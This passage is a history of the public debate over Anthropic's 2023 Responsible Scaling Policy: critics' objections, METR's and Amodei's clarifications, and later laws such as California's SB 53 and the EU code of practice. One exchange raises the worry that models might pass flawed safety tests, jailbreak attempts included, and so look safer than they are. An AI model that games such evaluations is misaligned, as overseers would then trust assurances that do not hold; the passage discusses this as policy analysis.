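An early critic, the commenter in the announcement thread who wished the document did not exist, expected the policy to harm efforts to win an ambitious slowdown. The commenter argued that self-regulation often either prevents later laws or gives the state a template to enforce. Anthropic's template let a company keep scaling past capability levels that the commenter considered potentially catastrophic, with security that at least one state could very likely defeat. Campaigners could ask for much more, because most Americans favoured slowing AI down and more policymakers were becoming worried.

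Campos, posting as simeon_c, explained why a weak template might last. He thought policymakers settle for a rule that looks good enough to stakeholders and then seldom revisit it. He gave the example of cookie banners under European privacy law, which annoyed everyone but still hadn't been fixed after seven years. European standards took at least five years to update by default. Nuclear power and aviation had become much safer, but over decades and after accidents.

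Karnofsky answered a similar comment by saying that companies often revise their own policies much faster than an industry revises its standards. He was right about Anthropic, which replaced most of the numbers in its policy within thirteen months. But Campos's examples were mainly laws and official standards, and he was concerned about what would happen once a government had adopted the framework. Quick revision also doesn't always make a policy stricter. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0.

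Campos also objected to the word "compromise". The people Karnofsky had listed were all less worried than he was, and Campos thought it meaningless to speak of a compromise that ignored everyone more worried than Karnofsky. Karnofsky confirmed that he had meant people who wanted less caution. He thought compromising with them was the most likely way to make progress.

Aysja questioned whether a compromise was worth having, comparing it to negotiating with someone who wants to kill you over how many limbs they may take. Karnofsky had written that it felt wrong to fight an improvement just because people might mistake it for sufficient progress. Aysja replied that if people did make this mistake, the supposed improvement would not be one. In Aysja's view, companies would have more reason to pass their tests than to make sure their systems were safe, and a model that passed flawed tests would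 look safer than it was. Karnofsky answered that being a compromise counts in a proposal's favour but does not settle whether to adopt it.

Aysja's argument is convincing if people do mistake RSPs for a solution. That depended partly on how supporters described RSPs, and much of the remaining debate was about those descriptions.

### The dispute over how supporters described RSPs

Akash expected RSPs to help or harm mainly through what policymakers heard about them. METR had originally described RSPs as a "potential middle ground" between people who wanted measures such as moratoriums and people who thought it was too early to worry. On a podcast on 6 October, Dario Amodei called an indefinite or fixed-term pause an "extreme position". He had some sympathy for it, but said it didn't make much sense to him.

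A reader asked Akash where METR had called supporters of a moratorium extreme. Akash admitted that the word was imprecise and edited the comment, but still thought METR had implied that these people were unrealistic and at one end of a spectrum. Akash would have been more sympathetic if METR and Anthropic had said that a moratorium, a licensing system or a federal agency monitoring the risks would be great, and that RSPs might be useful in the meantime. Akash also argued that respected organisations made such measures less realistic by calling them unrealistic.

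Karnofsky's reassurance covered what would happen if political support for regulation was strong or weak, but not whether RSPs would change that support. Akash thought the British government wanted something substantial to show its voters, and that if companies offered it a mild solution, it might accept that and lose interest in anything stronger.

Akash also didn't want regulators to start from the RSP approach, under which a company could keep scaling until someone found evidence of danger. Governments might have been willing to make companies show that scaling was safe before continuing. One reply was that good RSPs would put the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic's 2023 policy mostly did not do this below ASL-4, though the 2024 version came closer.

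Some critics believed that companies were deliberately diluting the policy debate. Akash mentioned this accusation but was not yet convinced of it. A commenter on Christiano's post said that RSPs supported regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The commenter argued that Anthropic had invented a framework that ignored established risk management, and that getting governments to enforce it would create an appearance of safety. Amodei's podcast remarks show that he disagreed with people who wanted a pause, but they are poor evidence that he was trying to prevent regulation.

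Connor Leahy, who was associated with the AI company Conjecture, had argued publicly against scaling up AI systems. He and his co-author, Gabe, accused many people in AI safety of lying for personal gain. They said these people privately believed all progress towards AGI should stop, but publicly promoted RSPs because these seemed feasible. They said this made their own work harder, because politicians and investors told them that most of the field disagreed with them. They singled out Christiano's as the "loudest silence".

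Christiano undercut that example in a post published the same day, saying that a durable, well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk further than RSPs could. One reader pointed out that supporting a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 without lying, provided they don't hide their preference for $20. Another reader wondered whether most of the people Leahy and Gabe accused held the belief they were supposedly hiding.

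Leahy and Gabe were wrong to call this lying, but they had identified a real problem. Lawmakers who heard only the $15 proposal could reasonably conclude that nobody serious wanted $20. Karnofsky partly agreed and said he wanted supporters of RSPs to be open about their wider views, so that nobody would think they were offering RSPs as a better alternative to regulation.

In a footnote to its edit of 26 October, METR explains that readers had worried about two misunderstandings: that RSPs were a good substitute for regulation, and that conditional pauses were a good substitute for an immediate global pause, if one could be achieved reliably. In the new text, METR describes RSPs as a first step that companies concerned about safety can take themselves, rather than as a middle ground, and adds that they were not designed for policymakers.

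Akash was still unhappy with Christiano's post, partly because it claimed that very good RSPs might cut the risk tenfold. Akash thought a policymaker would hear this as an endorsement of the plan. Christiano replied that his estimate assumed very good implementation and mainly reflected the chance of getting strong evidence of danger before a catastrophe. He added that if making AI safe proved extremely difficult, very good RSPs would require a much longer pause, and he didn't know whether that would be feasible even with the evidence.

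### Amodei's remarks at the summit

Amodei addressed the question in his remarks for the British summit in early November. He compared AI to a car industry in which each new model might unexpectedly gain a dangerous power, such as supersonic speed. He said companies therefore needed to test often and decide beforehand how they would respond. He had spent 10–20% of his time on Anthropic's policy for three months, and a co-founder had spent half of theirs.

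Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that RSPs were a "prototype" for regulation, not a substitute for it. He did not want governments to copy Anthropic's policy into law, because it was a first attempt and almost certainly flawed. Instead, he hoped companies would improve on one another's policies while governments turned the best parts of each into testing and auditing systems with proper oversight.

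One commenter was glad that Amodei had said this explicitly, but thought the prototype's value would depend on what companies had to prove. A strong rule would require them to understand a model well enough to give something close to a formal guarantee about its dangers, while a weak one might let a company scale up another tenfold because its experts had failed to jailbreak the current model. The commenter mainly criticised Amodei for not saying what should happen if no company could show that its models were safe. The commenter wanted him to say that a long pause might then be necessary, and that Anthropic was open to a ban on development above some level of computing power except within a multinational organisation.

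By the summit, METR, Christiano, Karnofsky and Amodei had all said publicly that RSPs were not a replacement for regulation. But Amodei's statement left open his critics' main concern, which was how strict the final rules should be.

### What companies and governments did next

Other developers soon adopted policies of the same general kind, and legislators followed:

| Date | Measure | What it shares with the 2023 policy | Legal force |
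|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Limits on the risk at which OpenAI may release a model or continue developing it | Voluntary |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | A list of dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards | Voluntary |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | A promise to publish a framework and, in extreme cases, not to develop a model | Voluntary |
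| September 2024 | California's SB 1047 | A written safety and security protocol | None; the governor vetoed it |
| July 2025 | European Union's code of practice | A safety framework, and a decision on whether the risks are acceptable before going ahead | A voluntary way to comply with a binding law, the AI Act |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | A published framework for catastrophic risk, which the developer must follow | Law since January 2026 |

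METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers that had published such a policy by the time Anthropic's reached version 2.2. According to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had similar "bones" but used different names for their thresholds.

In one respect the laws turned out much as Hubinger had hoped, since they apply to companies that would not have volunteered. The AI Act, for example, still binds Meta, which refused to sign the European code in 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the Act since August 2026.

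But neither California nor the European Union specified which test results should make a company stop. Under SB 53, developers choose their own thresholds and must then follow the framework they publish. They can change it if they publish the new version and their reasons. Under the European code, a signatory may go ahead only if it judges a model's risks acceptable, but it largely defines "acceptable" itself. This is close to what the commenter in the announcement thread had predicted, that self-regulation might become a template for the state to enforce.

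It is harder to show that the template displaced something stronger. SB 1047, the more demanding of the two Californian bills, failed. Governor Gavin Newsom said he objected because it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He did not say that the companies' own policies were enough. He may have had other reasons, but nothing in his explanation supports the fear that voluntary policies would make lawmakers think the problem was solved.

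### What the 2023 policy can take credit for

Greenblatt called Anthropic's policy a probable catalyst for similar ones, citing the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, the Seoul commitments and SB 1047. The order of events fits his claim, but several of these developments had begun independently. METR was already discussing RSPs with several parties in September 2023, and by mid-October Hubinger had heard positive signals from other companies. Scott Wiener, the California state senator whose press release METR had cited that September, later wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53.

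METR therefore probably deserves more credit for its idea than Anthropic does for its document. By going first, Anthropic gave others a concrete example and showed that a leading developer could publish such a policy without losing its customers. OpenAI and the Californian legislature might well have acted without that example, though perhaps more slowly or with less use of the if-then structure.

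The reviewer who returned to Hubinger's post in early 2025 thought his plan looked worse than it had in 2023. If powerful AI arrived soon, the reviewer saw no likely way to get reasonable RSPs from 80% of companies first. Even with those RSPs in place, American politics might prevent durable enforcement. The European AI Act was the closest thing to durable enforcement, but Europe might have too little leverage over the companies. The reviewer was somewhat too pessimistic about American legislation, since SB 53 became law later that year. But the reviewer wanted good RSPs enforced, and SB 53 does not require a developer's framework to be good.

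Karnofsky judged in February 2026 that the requirement to have something like an RSP made up a substantial part of the most promising regulation that had passed or come close to passing. But he did not think governments had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under stated conditions. He had found that policymakers cared enormously about what companies could do without slowing down, so it was much easier to require something companies were already doing.

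He changed his strategy accordingly. In 2023, he had hoped that if companies agreed on what an ambitious safety regime would look like, governments would be more likely to create one. By 2026, he focused more on getting companies to adopt useful practices that did not slow them down, so that regulators could gradually require those practices. He still wanted companies to describe the more ambitious regime, and Anthropic opens version 3.4 of its policy with recommendations for the whole industry.

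Karnofsky also thought regulators might react to version 3.0 in two ways. They might dismiss its recommendations as empty talk, since Anthropic was not promising to follow them unilaterally, or they might conclude that they could not leave safety to the companies. He saw some truth in both conclusions and thought it was better for regulators to know it.

His observation about policymakers supports Hubinger's decision to start with companies, but it also means that a company can make regulation harder by dropping a commitment. For example, a legislator who wanted to require security against state attackers could quote Anthropic's recommendation to the industry, but could not cite Anthropic as a company that had already committed to such security.
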